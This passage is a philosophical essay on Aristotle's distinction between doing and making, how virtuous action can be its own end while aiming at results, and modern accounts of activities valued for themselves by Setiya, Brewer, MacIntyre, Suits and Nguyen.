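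The lyre is an awkward example, however. In Book II of the *Ethics*, Aristotle uses learning to play it as an example of how people learn crafts by practising them. Playing the lyre also counts as a craft by the sign of willing error, since a musician who plays a wrong note on purpose is better than one who can't help it. Playing has no separate product, but playing well is not yet acting well, since a person might play beautifully while ignoring a neighbour's calls for help.

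We can see how the two distinctions differ by asking whether an activity is complete at every moment, whether it has a separate product, and whether the agent chooses it as acting well.

| Case | Complete at every moment? | Separate product? | Chosen as acting well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contemplation | Yes, on Aristotle's view | No | Yes, if the person chooses it as part of living well |
| Playing the lyre | Playing is; playing a piece through is not | No | Possibly, but the musician may care only about the fee |
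| Healing a patient | No | Yes, the patient's health | Possibly, depending on why and how the doctor treats the patient |
| Building a house for a friend | No | Yes, the house | Yes, if helping the friend in this way is the right thing to do and the builder does it for that reason |
| Legislating | No | Yes, a law | Yes, if the legislator acts with practical wisdom |

Contemplation comes closest to fitting both distinctions. Jansen (2003), in *Planners, Deciders, Performers*, treats it as the one clear case of *praxis* without *poiesis*. According to Natali, however, only divine contemplation is purely complete activity, because human thinking passes from one part of its object to another. Aristotle also separates contemplative thought from practical thought in Book VI. He says that Thales and Anaxagoras had philosophic wisdom but lacked practical wisdom, because they knew remarkable things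 but were ignorant of their own advantage. A person uses practical wisdom to decide whether to spend an afternoon on geometry, but not to do the geometry itself.

Healing is a process that is incomplete until it produces health, but a doctor can still choose it as a way of acting well. Jansen observes that a doctor can decide only to use her skill, since the patient's recovery also depends on the patient's condition. If the patient dies despite excellent care, the doctor has failed to produce health but may have acted as well as anyone could. A further puzzle is how she can aim at the patient's recovery and still have acting well as her end.

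Building a house for a friend has the same structure. Aristotle himself puts lawmaking under practical wisdom, although it resembles a craft in taking time and leaving a lasting product. He calls legislative wisdom the controlling part of the practical wisdom concerned with the city. The likely reason is that a legislator has to decide what citizens should do and avoid. That is a question about living well, and no specification given in advance, like the plans for a house, settles it.

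Angier refuses to reduce the distinction between doing and making to the one between complete activity and unfinished process, because the ends of arts such as dancing and gymnastics seem to lie within the performance. Polansky replies that if production is always a kind of motion, these arts are unfinished processes too, even though their ends are internal. His reply may keep dancing out of the class of complete activities, but it does not solve the problem of the doctor, whose treatment is plainly a process and may also be a case of acting well.

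Making can also involve doing, as Kosman's two descriptions of building suggested. *Making a change*, a thesis on the *Metaphysics*, likewise separates the exercise of a craft, which it counts as *energeia*, from the change the craftsman produces in something else.

### Two classes of act or two descriptions

Interpreters disagree about whether doing and making are two classes of act or two ways of describing and evaluating the same act. The blunt statement in chapter 4 favours two classes. Natali develops a version of this reading by treating actions as complete activities and productions as unfinished processes. To account for the physical movements in human action, he places human action on a spectrum that runs from production and natural movement to divine contemplation.

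Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises several objections to using completeness to define *praxis*. Many virtuous acts proceed in steps towards a goal, as when a wealthy citizen organizes a chorus for the city. Such an act may be worth choosing for itself even if it fails, but Aristotle's explanation is that it is noble, not that the citizen has already organized the chorus at every moment of organizing it. A lion watching its prey also seems to be engaged in a complete activity as much as a person thinking is, yet Aristotle denies that animals act in the strict sense. These objections seem decisive against this definition, though they do not refute every version of the two-class reading.

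Müller defends a version of the distinction that does not depend on completeness. Joe and Luca take part in one production, building the room, but they perform different actions. Joe is helping a friend, while Luca is making his family's life better. Joe's calculations about the beams are only part of his action, which also includes his aim of helping Luca. This explains well how making can serve doing. But Müller also says that we can treat an act such as giving money to charity either as something to be made, with steps that anyone could follow, or as something done to satisfy a particular desire. That claim comes close to the view he rejects, that one activity is a making under one description and a doing under another.

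John Ackrill argued in 1978 that actions are often or always productions and that productions are often or always actions. He took this to be a serious problem for Aristotle, but Jansen tries to build a theory on it. When a man pushes his car, he exercises an ability. This exercise is a *praxis* so far as it takes place in him and a *poiesis* so far as it takes place in the car, which may not end up where he wants it. Jansen concludes that a *praxis* cannot fail if the agent has the ability and decides to use it. This seems to leave out *eupraxia*, or acting well, since a man who pushes his neighbour's car into a river exercises the same ability just as successfully.

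*Sind Praxis und Poiesis fundamental verschieden?* ("Are Praxis and Poiesis Fundamentally Different?", 2020) grants that Aristotle's text supports both answers and tries to settle the question by argument. It argues that every action has both an internal and an external goal, since the agent wants to carry out the action and also wants carrying it out to lead to its completion. This fits healing, building and legislating well, but it may be too strong as a claim about every action, since it is hard to say what completion a person looking at the sea is aiming at.

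Angier's version, on which doing and making are two ways of evaluating what people do, accounts for most of the evidence. We can ask whether the roof of Joe's room keeps out the rain, and the answer does not depend on his motives. We can also ask whether he did well to build it for this friend, given what it took from his own family, and here his motives matter a great deal. The main difficulty is Aristotle's statement that doing is not making and making is not doing. But in chapter 4 he is distinguishing two abilities and how to define them, and two definitions can differ completely while a single event satisfies both. Selling and betraying are defined differently, and neither is a form of the other, but a man who sells a friend's private letters does both.

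If this reading is right, an agent whose ultimate end was acting well might build houses, treat the sick and draft laws, and care about the results. It would differ from an agent that wanted only houses in how it decided what to build and in whether it stopped when building was no longer the right thing to do.

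## How an act can be its own end and still aim at a result

A woman who builds a house for a friend may be acting well, in which case acting well is her end. But she also wants the house to stand and her friend to be comfortable in it. Aristotle seems to give conflicting accounts of how these ends fit together. He says in some passages that virtuous action is an end in itself, and in others that it aims at something beyond itself. In one of the latter, he concludes that the most splendid virtuous actions are not worth choosing for themselves.

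Aristotle's main example of courage is a soldier who faces death in battle. Suppose a soldier holds a mountain pass through the night to keep an invading army away from his city. He picks his position well, stays as long as he is needed and takes no pointless risks. In the morning he learns that the city has fallen anyway, because a second force arrived by sea. A good account of virtuous action should explain why he held the pass and what, if anything, he achieved.

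### The conflicting texts

In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that good action is its own end. In Book X, chapter 6, he looks for the activity in which happiness consists, and says that an activity is choiceworthy for itself when people seek nothing from it beyond the activity. Virtuous actions seem to be of this kind, because doing fine and good things is choiceworthy for its own sake. Aristotle has a strong reason to want this result, because if happiness is activity in accordance with virtue, and people always choose happiness for itself, then acting bravely cannot be merely a means to something else.

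One chapter later, he compares the life of action with the life of contemplation. Only contemplation seems to be loved for itself, because nothing comes of it except contemplating, whereas from practical activity we gain something apart from the action. People wage war to have peace, and nobody chooses war for its own sake. A man who turned his friends into enemies so that there would be battles would seem utterly murderous. Politicians seek power and honours, or a happiness for themselves and their fellow citizens that is distinct from political activity. Aristotle concludes that political and military actions are nobler and greater than other virtuous actions, but that they aim at a further end and are not worth choosing for themselves.

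Results also play a large role in Aristotle's portraits of the virtues in Books III to V. Hirji (2018) sets out the evidence in *Acting virtuously as an end in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*, drawing on a 2002 article by Jennifer Whiting. The generous person gives the right amount to the right people at the right time, and the amount seems to be right because of how much good it does them. The brave person faces death to keep the city safe. The just person aims at the distribution of benefits and harms that a stable city requires. It would be hard to explain why these acts are generous, brave or just without mentioning the people they are supposed to help.

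John Ackrill stated the problem most sharply in "Aristotle on Action" (1978). His examples are a brave man who fights his way uphill to relieve a garrison and a just man who pays off a debt by mending his neighbour's fence. If doing and making are different, paying the debt is a doing and mending the fence is a making, yet the man has done only one thing. Kim, in *The Two Categorizations of Goods in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*, describes the contradiction that scholars have debated since. Aristotle says in Book VI that virtuous action is choiceworthy for itself, to distinguish it from production, but he denies this in Book X to distinguish it from contemplation.

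Hirji explains that the difficulty is more than a matter of wording. If the soldier holds the pass because of what this will do for the city, we need to know why it is also part of his own happiness. But if he holds it because acting bravely is part of his happiness, his motive looks selfish, and the city's danger becomes an opportunity for him. Zavaliy (2022) adds that a warrior who is willing to die cannot have his own *eudaimonia* as his goal. This is surely right about happiness he might hope to enjoy after the battle, but less clearly right about happiness that consists in acting well, which he could have while he fights.

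### Choosing something for itself and for something else

One might reply that many things are worth choosing both for themselves and for their results. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates says that the best goods are of this kind. In Book I of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that we choose honour, pleasure, understanding and every virtue both for themselves, since we would choose them even if nothing came of them, and for the sake of happiness. Kim calls these "hybrid goods" and distinguishes them from "transitional goods", which are choiceworthy only for the sake of something else, and "terminal goods", such as happiness, which are choiceworthy only for themselves.

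In Book X, however, Aristotle appears to leave no room for hybrid goods, because he treats "choiceworthy for itself" and "choiceworthy for nothing else" as interchangeable. Kim follows Thomas Aquinas in reading the first phrase as "choiceworthy *only* for itself". On this reading, fighting fails a condition that contemplation meets, but it may still be choiceworthy both for itself and for the sake of peace.

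Kim disagrees with Aquinas about what "something else" refers to. Kim reads it as always meaning a more complete good in Book I, as happiness is more complete than virtue. In Book X, Kim takes it to mean anything separate from the activity, including honour and power, which Aristotle ranks below virtuous action. The *Ethics* opens with the claim that products are better than the activities that produce them, but if Kim is right, someone can act for the sake of a result without the result being a higher end than the action. For example, a general may fight to increase his city's power, and fighting well may still be worth more than the power he wins.

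This removes the conflict between Books I and X, but chapters 6 and 7 of Book X still seem inconsistent. Kim argues that in chapter 6 Aristotle is only reporting a common opinion. Aristotle says there that virtuous actions "seem" to be choiceworthy for nothing beyond themselves, and immediately says the same about amusements, but he goes on to deny that happiness consists in amusements. Hirji also notes the cautious wording, but points out that Aristotle ends the chapter by affirming that happiness lies in virtuous activities and not in amusements. So even if Aristotle drops the claim that people seek nothing beyond virtuous action, he seems to keep the claim that it is an end.

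Sarah Broadie offers a way to reconcile the two chapters. She suggests that the best reason to go into politics may be that political activity is worthwhile in itself, but that politicians still have to pursue particular goals, and their success depends partly on other people. Kim objects that this does not adequately account for Aristotle's blunt statement that people seek nothing beyond the activity. Broadie's suggestion also fits a person choosing a career better than it fits the soldier, who would have preferred that nobody invade.

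Saying that brave acts are valuable in two ways does not explain why the two go together. Hirji argues that courage cannot be like a hobby that is enjoyable and also happens to earn money. If brave action is part of human happiness, this should not be a coincidence, and neither should its aim at something good beyond itself.

### One act under two descriptions

In a 1986 review of a book by David Charles, Terence Irwin suggested that a single act can be a *praxis* because of some of its properties and a *poiesis* because of others. Whiting later took up the suggestion. Charles had tried to reconstruct a consistent theory of action from Aristotle's scattered remarks. Jansen contrasts this attempt with Ackrill's verdict that the remarks are seriously inconsistent.

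The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that people act under descriptions, so one event can be several actions. Pakaluk, in *The Great Question of Practical Truth, and a Diminutive Answer*, illustrates her view with a hiker who performs four actions at once. He drops a rock off a cliff, and by doing so shows his companion how exposed their position is. By showing this, he frightens the companion, which was the point, and so proves to himself that he is the braver of the two.

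In the same way, the soldier delays an army and stands by his fellow citizens when they are in danger. Delaying the army is a making because its end, the safety of the city, comes after it. Standing by his fellow citizens is a doing, which he chooses as a way of acting well. When the city falls, he has still stood by them, though he failed to make the city safe. Similarly, Ackrill's debtor pays a debt by mending his neighbour's fence. If the fence blows down the next day, the neighbour may need a new one but cannot reasonably say that the debtor never tried to pay.

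This seems correct, but it leaves the two descriptions too loosely connected. The soldier counts as standing by his city only because he went up to the pass to delay the army. So the description that makes his act an end in itself depends on the one that relates it to a result, and we still need to know how. Hirji thinks Irwin and Whiting are right to allow both descriptions, and sets out to explain why they belong together.

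### The result as part of what the soldier chooses

Whiting's own explanation starts from friendship. To love a friend for herself is to love her for the features that make her who she is. Likewise, to choose a brave action for itself is to choose it for the features that make it the kind of action it is, including the good consequences it is meant to have. On this view, the soldier holding the pass does not have to decide whether he is acting for the sake of the act itself or for the city, because the intention to protect others is part of what makes it the brave act he chose.

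Whiting also has to explain how the soldier's act contributes to his happiness. She uses an idea that Ackrill made prominent in a 1974 lecture on *eudaimonia*, that "for the sake of" can relate a part to a whole. Judson's memoir *John Lloyd Ackrill* (2009) quotes Ackrill's example of a golfer on holiday. The golfer putts because she wants to play golf, and she plays golf for the sake of a good holiday. Putting is part of playing golf, so she does not have to finish putting before the golf can begin. Similarly, holding the pass could be part of the soldier's living well, rather than a means to a good life afterwards.

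Even if the city falls, Whiting can say that the soldier's act remains choiceworthy, because its intended consequences were good whether or not they came about. He still has every reason to grieve, because he wanted the consequences themselves. But Whiting raises a problem for her own view. If the soldier holds the pass partly to exercise his virtue and so be happy, he seems to have one thought too many, since we would expect a brave man to be thinking about the city.

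In *Actuar por una razón* (2017), the Spanish translation of her essay "Acting for a Reason", Christine Korsgaard argues that for Aristotle and Immanuel Kant, the purpose is part of the description of the action, and an agent chooses the whole of "this act for the sake of this end". She contrasts this view with that of John Stuart Mill, who held that all action is for the sake of some end and that the rules of action must take their character from that end. Korsgaard takes Mill to mean that action is essentially production, so that an action is good if it brings about something good.

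Korsgaard calls the thing done an "act" and the act together with its purpose an "action". Dancing is an act, while dancing for the joy of it and dancing to dodge bullets are two different actions. Kant asks about a man bitten by a rabid dog who kills himself so that he will not harm others when he goes mad. His action is different from killing oneself to escape one's troubles, and Kant's condemnation of that action does not settle whether the man's is wrong.

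In Korsgaard's own example, which is close to the case of the pass, a soldier gives his life for his city's victory, for instance by cutting the enemy off from reinforcements. Aristotle says that the brave man acts for his country or his friends, that he chooses the action for itself, and that he acts for the sake of the noble. Korsgaard argues that these motives don't compete, because only the country's victory is the soldier's purpose. He chooses the whole action for itself, which is giving his life, at this moment and in this way, for that victory. "Noble" describes the value he sees in that whole action, not something further he hopes to gain from it.

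Korsgaard uses the example of Jack, who goes to Chicago because his mother needs help, to answer the charge that doing an act for its own sake is selfish. If her need simply moves him, he seems no more rational than a lioness protecting her cubs. If he goes because going would be a good action, he seems self-absorbed, since he should be thinking about his mother. Korsgaard replies that Jack's purpose is to help her, and that he judges the whole action, going to Chicago to help her, to be worth doing. His concern for the goodness of the action therefore need not replace his concern for his mother's need.

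The soldier therefore does everything he chose to do if he holds the pass in order to save the city, even if the city falls. But the result he aims at still bears on whether he chose well. Korsgaard describes him as giving his life at the right moment, when something especially good can come of it and not before it is necessary. A soldier who died defending a pass that he could easily have known the enemy would never use would have had the same purpose, but he would not have chosen well.

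This account covers too much. Korsgaard says that even Kant's prudent shopkeeper, who is honest because honesty is good for business, chooses a whole action as worth doing for itself, namely charging fair prices in order to profit from a good reputation. A mason who lays bricks for wages could say the same about his work, so choosing an action for itself no longer distinguishes doing from making. To distinguish them, Korsgaard needs the further idea that only some combinations of act and purpose are noble.

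### Virtuous actions and acting virtuously

Hirji finds the missing distinction in Book II, chapter 4, where Aristotle answers a puzzle about moral education. People become just by doing just things, but it may seem that nobody could do just things without already being just. Aristotle replies that even in grammar, people can get things right without already having the skill. Someone can write a correct sentence by luck or because another person told them what to write, but they write it as a grammarian does only if they use their own knowledge of grammar. Likewise, people can do just things before they can do them justly, which also takes the knowledge, choice and settled character mentioned earlier.

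Hirji therefore distinguishes a virtuous action from acting virtuously. An action is virtuous chiefly because of the good result it aims at, so a person with a bad character can perform one. For example, an unjust official may distribute public resources as people deserve, but only to win favour with the powerful. Acting virtuously means performing such an action as an exercise of one's own good character and practical wisdom. Acting virtuously is an end in itself because it is an excellent performance of the characteristic human work, and Aristotle identifies such performance with happiness in Book I.

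The conflicting texts can then be about different things. Aristotle means actions that anyone might perform when he says that political and military actions aim beyond themselves, and he means performing them well when he says that good action is its own end. Hirji thinks Aristotle's Greek supports this reading, since *eupraxia* and the phrase for actions "in accordance with virtue" plausibly refer to the exercise of virtue, not to the deed.

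But nobody can act virtuously without performing a virtuous action. Hirji argues that good character and practical wisdom together are an ability to respond to what is valuable through action. A geometer can exercise her knowledge just by thinking, as long as nothing interferes, but a brave person can exercise courage only by doing something that aims at a good result, such as protecting a city. Simply giving the soldier's act two descriptions left out this connection between exercising virtue and aiming at a result.

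It also makes selfish virtue self-defeating. To act bravely, the soldier has to understand why the city is worth protecting, apart from what protecting it does for him, and be moved by this. If he treats the city as a means to his own excellence, he has misunderstood what is valuable in the situation and so is not exercising practical wisdom. Hirji allows that he may know he is acting virtuously and even be partly moved by this, but it cannot always be his main reason.

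Many commentators reject Hirji's reading of Book II. They think that an action is fully virtuous only if a virtuous person performs it, and that Aristotle was speaking loosely when he called other people's actions just. He does say in the same chapter that actions are just when they are the kind a just person would do. Modern virtue ethicists have built their theories around a similar idea. Rosalind Hursthouse, for example, holds that an action is right if and only if a virtuous agent would characteristically do it in the circumstances.

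In *What's Aristotelian about neo-Aristotelian Virtue Ethics?* (2018), Hirji denies that Aristotle thought an action is just because a just person would do it. Aristotle does call actions just when they are what a just person would do, but Hirji takes this as a way to recognise just actions by relying on a just person's judgment, not as an account of what makes them just. Aristotle immediately adds that a just person is one who does these actions in the way that just people do them, which would be strange if he had already defined the actions by the person's character. There is also a practical reason to prefer Hirji's reading. A soldier who asked only what a brave man would do would make little progress in deciding how to act, because the brave man would be asking what the city needed.

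Suppose a mercenary who cares only about his pay holds the pass beside the soldier. On Hirji's account, they perform the same brave action, and when the city falls, the action fails to achieve its aim equally for both. But only the soldier has acted bravely. This success may not be complete, however. Hirji usually says that virtuous actions *aim* at good results, as the soldier's did, but she also describes virtue as a capacity to act so as to realize value. If the capacity is for bringing about good things, one could argue that a soldier whose city survives exercises it more fully than one whose city falls.

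### When the city falls anyway

Kim gives the firmest answer to this question. Brave action is necessarily choiceworthy in some way for its results, but not *as such*, that is, not simply as the action it is. Production is choiceworthy as such for its product, while contemplation need not aim at any result. Kim thinks much of the dispute since 1978 overlooked this point, including Charles's reply to Ackrill and Robert Heinaman's criticism of Charles. Virtuous action can therefore need to aim at a result, unlike contemplation, without being choiceworthy as such for that result, unlike production.

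Kim supports the claim about necessity with Aristotle's remarks about the gods in Book X, chapter 8. The gods are supremely happy, but brave and generous deeds would be trivial and unworthy of them. Such deeds respond to danger, need and other human troubles, which nobody would choose to have just to respond to them. The man who makes enemies of his friends to have battles fails to see this. The soldier's courage is part of his living well, but he has no reason to want an invasion so that he can show it.

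Kim supports the claim that an action's value does not depend on its success by citing Aristotle's statement in Book I that nobility "shines through" in misfortune. Aristotle is talking there about someone who bears many great misfortunes calmly, so the passage is only indirect evidence about actions that fail. Still, the contrast with craft is plausible. A shoemaker who fails to make a shoe has not achieved the purpose of shoemaking, however admirable his effort. But a soldier who has held the pass well has done what courage required of him, even though he badly wanted a different outcome.

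Kim's reading places the value of the action mainly in the exercise of the agent's own virtue. It comes closer than Whiting's or Hirji's to making results secondary, but it does not make them optional. Suppose a messenger tells the soldier at midnight that the city has already surrendered and that nobody is left for him to protect. He can no longer hold the pass to save the city, and he would do better to see whether he can help the survivors. If his end were simply to hold passes well, he would still have a reason to stay until morning. And if a landslide had blocked the pass before the army arrived, he could have gone home with nothing to regret.

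This concern for the result must also be effective. Before taking up his position, the soldier must find out whether the enemy can go around it, how long he needs to hold out, and whether a few men with axes could do more good by destroying a bridge. If he neglects these questions because he is thinking about how nobly he will stand there, he is not acting well, however much courage he shows.

On most readings, then, *praxis* involves a concern for outcomes that affects what the agent does. An agent whose end is acting well will often want the city to survive, look for the best way to save it and be sorry if it falls. Any argument about that agent's incentives has to allow for this concern, even though the agent does not judge the worth of its action solely by whether the city survives.

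## Modern accounts of activities valued for themselves

Since the 1970s, several philosophers have revived the idea that people value some activities apart from their results. Kieran Setiya wanted to understand why a successful career can feel empty, and Bernard Suits wanted to understand why a marathon runner doesn't take a taxi to the finishing line. Because they and others began from different problems, they disagree about how an activity's value depends on the goals people pursue within it.

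### Projects that end and activities that do not

In *The Midlife Crisis* (2014), Setiya argues that one kind of midlife crisis arises because our ends run out, and that the solution is to value ends that do not. He had experienced this kind of crisis himself. His academic career was good, and he did not think that philosophy was worthless or that he was likely to fail at it, but he no longer loved his career as he had ten years before. He would finish the paper he was writing and then write another, and teach one class of students and then teach more.

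Setiya borrows two terms from linguistics. A telic activity, such as walking home, aims at a final state that completes it, while an atelic activity has no such state. For example, he remarks in MIT News' *How philosophy can solve your midlife crisis* that people can spend time with their friends but cannot complete the project of doing so. In a later essay, *When Am I Done Being Good?*, he matches telic activities to Aristotle's *kinesis* and atelic activities to *energeia*.

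Suppose a woman's life gets its meaning from writing a book. She does not achieve what she values until she finishes, and then it is behind her and she needs another book. All her effort goes into removing from her life the thing that makes it meaningful. Setiya, quoted in Kauppinen's *Against Seizing the Day*, compares this to making friends "for the sake of saying goodbye".

He does not advise her to give up writing books, because he thinks almost every worthwhile project has an atelic counterpart. While she is writing a book about philosophy, she is also doing philosophy. The course blog *PHIL 3160* (2023) quotes another of his examples, in which a parent teaching a child to tie their shoelaces is also parenting. The parent can do both and choose which to value. The 2014 article goes further and recommends reversing the usual order of means and ends, so that "one pursues a common project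 in order to spend time with friends" (quoted in *The Meaning of Life; or, How to Avoid the Midlife Crisis*).

Setiya builds on Aristotle's distinction by explaining why it should matter to the person engaged in the activity, and he allows the same behaviour to count as both kinds of activity. Two philosophers might write the same pages on the same afternoon, one valuing only the finished book and the other mainly the thinking. If both fell ill and had to stop before finishing the book, the first would have gained nothing she valued from the afternoon, while the second would already have done some of the thinking.

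People can still fail at an activity they value for its process. Setiya points out that doing philosophy well is hard and that people often do it badly. But this failure depends on how well they are doing it now, whereas a project's failure depends on how it turns out.

Setiya has also come to think that activities that can never be finished can be a burden. If living well, Aristotle's own example, means treating other people as one should, nobody ever finishes it. Setiya tentatively uses this point to explain Kant's distinction between perfect duties, such as keeping a promise, and imperfect duties, such as helping people in need. On this suggestion, a person can complete the first kind but not the second. A borrower with ten instalments to pay has kept her promise when she makes the tenth payment, but she can never finish being fair to people.

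### Whether the process can do without the project

One worry about atelic activities is that we may be unable to describe them without mentioning telic ones. We can describe a stroll this way, but doing philosophy consists largely of trying to solve particular problems, and parenting consists largely of getting children fed, dressed and to school on time. Without these goals, there would be little left to value.

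An atelic activity can depend on goals without becoming telic. Parenting requires some goals of the right kind, such as the child learning to tie their shoelaces, but achieving any one of them does not bring parenting to an end.

Kauppinen raises a more serious objection, about value rather than description. He argues that the meaning of an atelic activity "piggybacks" on that of the telic activity it belongs to. An accountant who uses complex mathematics to swindle pensioners might begin to doubt that his life has meaning. Telling him to concentrate on the mathematics and forget its purpose would be little consolation. In Kauppinen's view, someone with no reason to pursue the project has no reason to engage in the process either.

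He also thinks that Setiya's advice leads to an incoherent state of mind, because a philosopher working on a puzzle has to take it seriously and so cannot be indifferent to whether she solves it. This seems unfair to Setiya, who grants that finishing projects has value of its own. The philosopher can want the solution very much and still think that the work would have been worth doing if she had never found it. The accountant example is harder to answer. It suggests that doing something skilfully and for its own sake is not enough when its purpose is bad, and Aristotle would agree, since he does not count a clever fraud as acting well.

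Kauppinen instead divides atelic activities into two kinds. Strongly atelic activities, such as a walk with no destination, have no aim beyond themselves. Weakly atelic activities have a distinct aim, but people can achieve it only through the activity and only for as long as the activity lasts. His examples include governing a country and bringing up a child. Someone who digs a canal to the Baltic can stop once it is finished, because the canal remains. But Lisa, who runs a dog shelter as a volunteer, achieves her aim again each day that she looks after the dogs well, and if she leaves, someone else has to take over.

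Lisa is more like Aristotle's soldier than the stroller is. She cares what happens to the dogs, and she can look after them well or badly. She could also hand the keys to someone who would do the job equally well without giving up her aim, so her aim differs from wanting to spend as many days as possible at the shelter.

Other critics doubt that finishing a project uses up its value. Kauppinen observes that completed projects often make later ones possible. A student who has worked through a difficult book may come away with ideas for new research and feel no emptiness. Gwen Bradford (2022) makes a related suggestion about "self-propagating" activities, in which new aspects of the goal appear as people progress towards it. Trying to understand justice may be an activity of this kind, unlike trying to publish a paper.

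Yoshizawa (2025), in *The Void of Meaningful Activity after Completion*, applies these ideas to the crisis that the philosopher John Stuart Mill described in his autobiography. Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he was working for came about at once, and realized that he would not. Setiya blames Mill's devotion to telic activities, and Bradford blames the fact that these activities did not lead to new ones. Yoshizawa thinks that Mill was also dismayed by the prospect of a period afterward with nothing meaningful to do. Yoshizawa argues that an early part of a long pursuit must have value of its own, because otherwise its value would vanish if the whole pursuit later failed.

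If Yoshizawa is right, Mill's achievements could keep their value even though he would need something else to do. Self-propagating pursuits might have helped him, but their goals keep expanding, so an agent devoted to one could be more like the robot that never wins enough chess than like someone out for a stroll.

### Learning what an activity is for

Setiya's examples are mostly activities whose appeal is easy to see. Talbot Brewer is more interested in activities he calls "dialectical". According to a review of his 2009 book *The Retrieval of Ethics* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, the value of these activities cannot be entirely clear at the outset and becomes clearer through taking part. His main examples are love and friendship, conversation, philosophy and art.

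Friendship is the clearest example of this structure. A man may be drawn to a new acquaintance without being able to say what is so good about her. As they spend time together, he comes to see what he admires in her, which also changes his idea of what being a good friend to her involves. He can then be a better friend, and so discover more to admire. Brewer found this pattern in early Christian writers such as Gregory of Nyssa, who described a longing for a God who is always more than people can understand.

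Brewer uses such activities to attack what he calls the "world-making" conception of agency, on which an action makes sense only in terms of the states of affairs that the agent expects it to bring about. On this view, even someone who does an action for its own sake is aiming to bring about a state of affairs, namely that the action occurs.

Brewer replies that this confuses what a desire leads people to do with its object. A woman who loves philosophy will often arrange her afternoon so that she can do some, but she loves philosophy itself, with its ideals and standards, and not the fact that she is doing it. Similarly, a man may travel a long way to sit beside his sick brother, and he wants to be there, but he loves his brother and not the state of affairs of being at his bedside.

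This adds to Aristotle an account of how people can act for an end before they can say exactly what it is. On Brewer's account, practical thinking leads from a description of the circumstances to a decision, and it also helps people understand what they are already doing so that they can do it better. A defender of the world-making conception could answer that the philosopher has wanted the same state of affairs all along and is gradually finding out what it is. Brewer would have to insist that an ideal is something to appreciate and live up to, and that no list of states of affairs could replace it.

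The main difficulty for Brewer's view is that people who love an activity also want to get particular things done. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of wanting to write a philosophy paper, a desire that is fulfilled if the paper gets written and frustrated if it doesn't. On Brewer's view, however, an action seems only to express a desire, as laughing expresses joy, so it is hard to see how anyone could set an end and then fall short of it. The reviewer suggests that love for an ideal gives rise to desires to do specific things that would realize it. This seems a sensible repair that preserves Brewer's main point, since the philosopher can value her paper as one limited way of living up to an ideal, but it also means that she has ordinary goals when she writes.

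The reviewer also thinks that Brewer exaggerates how widely philosophers hold the world-making conception. Kantians and others have long denied that acting rightly consists only in making valuable events happen, although denying this does not provide an alternative account. Cordner (2014), in *Dialectical Activity, Ritual, and Value*, accepts much of Brewer's criticism but argues that Brewer cannot do justice to ritual. For instance, mourners may say the same words at every funeral, and the words may matter to them even if repetition does not deepen their understanding.

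### Goods that only the activity can give

In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre defines a practice as a complex cooperative activity that already exists in a society, has its own standards of excellence, and offers goods that people can achieve only by trying to meet those standards. A beginner at chess, for example, cannot decide what counts as playing well, whereas friends can largely work out between themselves what their friendship is about.

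MacIntyre imagines teaching chess to a child who has no interest in the game but loves sweets. He offers the child sweets for playing and more for winning. As long as the child plays only for the sweets, he or she has every reason to cheat if nobody will notice. But in time the child may come to enjoy the goods of chess itself, such as a particular kind of analytical skill and strategic imagination. A child who cheats then will be defeating "not me, but himself or herself", because cheating may win the game but does nothing to achieve these goods.

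Sweets are an external good because the child could get them in other ways, perhaps by tidying a bedroom. For adults, external goods include money, status and power. The skill and imagination that chess develops are internal goods, available only through chess or something very like it. *Missing the point?* (2026) applies the distinction to universities, where students who use generative AI uncritically may obtain a qualification without learning to think through the subject.

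MacIntyre's distinction between internal and external goods does not match Aristotle's distinction between doing and making. *Missing the point?* explains this with MacIntyre's example of portrait painting, whose internal goods include both the life of a painter and excellent portraits. A portrait is a product that remains after the painter finishes work. It differs from her fee because its excellence can't be explained without referring to the art of painting. MacIntyre therefore counts products among the things that people value in an activity. He also adds to Aristotle's account a history of shared standards that newcomers must learn from more experienced practitioners.

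MacIntyre also distinguishes practices from institutions. Chess is a practice, while a chess club is an institution, which has to raise money, own equipment and hand out prizes and offices. Angier (2023), in a chapter named after MacIntyre's book *After Virtue*, says that practices aim at shared internal goods, while institutions are organized to pursue external ones. MacIntyre thinks that practices cannot last long without institutions, which gives even a player who loves only chess some reason to care whether the club can pay its rent. But he also thinks that the competition for money and status in institutions constantly threatens to corrupt practices.

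The separation is especially difficult to maintain for productive work. *Moral Education at Work* (Sinnicks, 2017) discusses Paul Hager's objection that practical and productive activities are more closely tied to external goods than other activities are. A chess player can ignore money for the length of a game, but a furniture workshop needs money to buy wood. The objection shows that someone can need external goods in order to keep pursuing internal ones, though not that the maker of a good table cares only about the price.

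### Goals adopted for the sake of the struggle

A child who no longer plays for sweets still plays to win. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Bernard Suits tried to explain what kind of goal winning is. His short definition of playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". *Games and the Art of Agency* (Nguyen 2019) sets out the longer version. A game has a goal that can be described without mentioning the rules, such as getting a ball through a hoop. The rules forbid the easiest ways of achieving it, such as using a ladder. The players accept both the goal and the rules because of the activity these make possible.

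Nguyen thinks this covers only some games, since make-believe need not involve obstacles. He distinguishes two reasons for playing the games it does cover. An achievement player wants to win, either for its own sake or for something that follows from winning, such as prize money. A striving player takes on the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. Many people play for both reasons.

His example of striving is playing racquetball with his wife. They are evenly matched, and he tries as hard as he can to beat her. If a professional offered free lessons to him alone, he might reasonably refuse because they would spoil the contest, whereas someone who simply wanted to win more games would accept. Party games provide further evidence. In one, the players put paper bags over their heads and try to pull off each other's. The last player wearing a bag wins, and the best part is watching the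 winner stumble about without realizing that the game is over. The players have to really try to win for the game to be fun, even though winning is not why they are playing.

Nguyen calls such goals "disposable ends". Players new to a board game have no interest in collecting green tokens. Once they learn that the player with the most green tokens wins, they may try hard to get every one, but they stop caring about the tokens when the game ends. Aristotle's bridles serve riding, but in striving play even the players' desire for the product serves the activity, because without this desire there would be no struggle.

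Keeping this larger purpose in mind would spoil the game. One ten-year-old boy enjoyed beating his father at Monopoly so much that he gave him money whenever he was about to go bankrupt, to keep the game going. A chess player without a clock who thought only about the pleasure of the struggle would have a reason to avoid checkmate. Nguyen concludes that players must temporarily treat winning almost as a final end, although they can still stop if the game is no fun, the fire alarm goes off or a friend in distress sends a message. He describes this as a temporary agency within a larger one, from which the player decides whether to go on playing.

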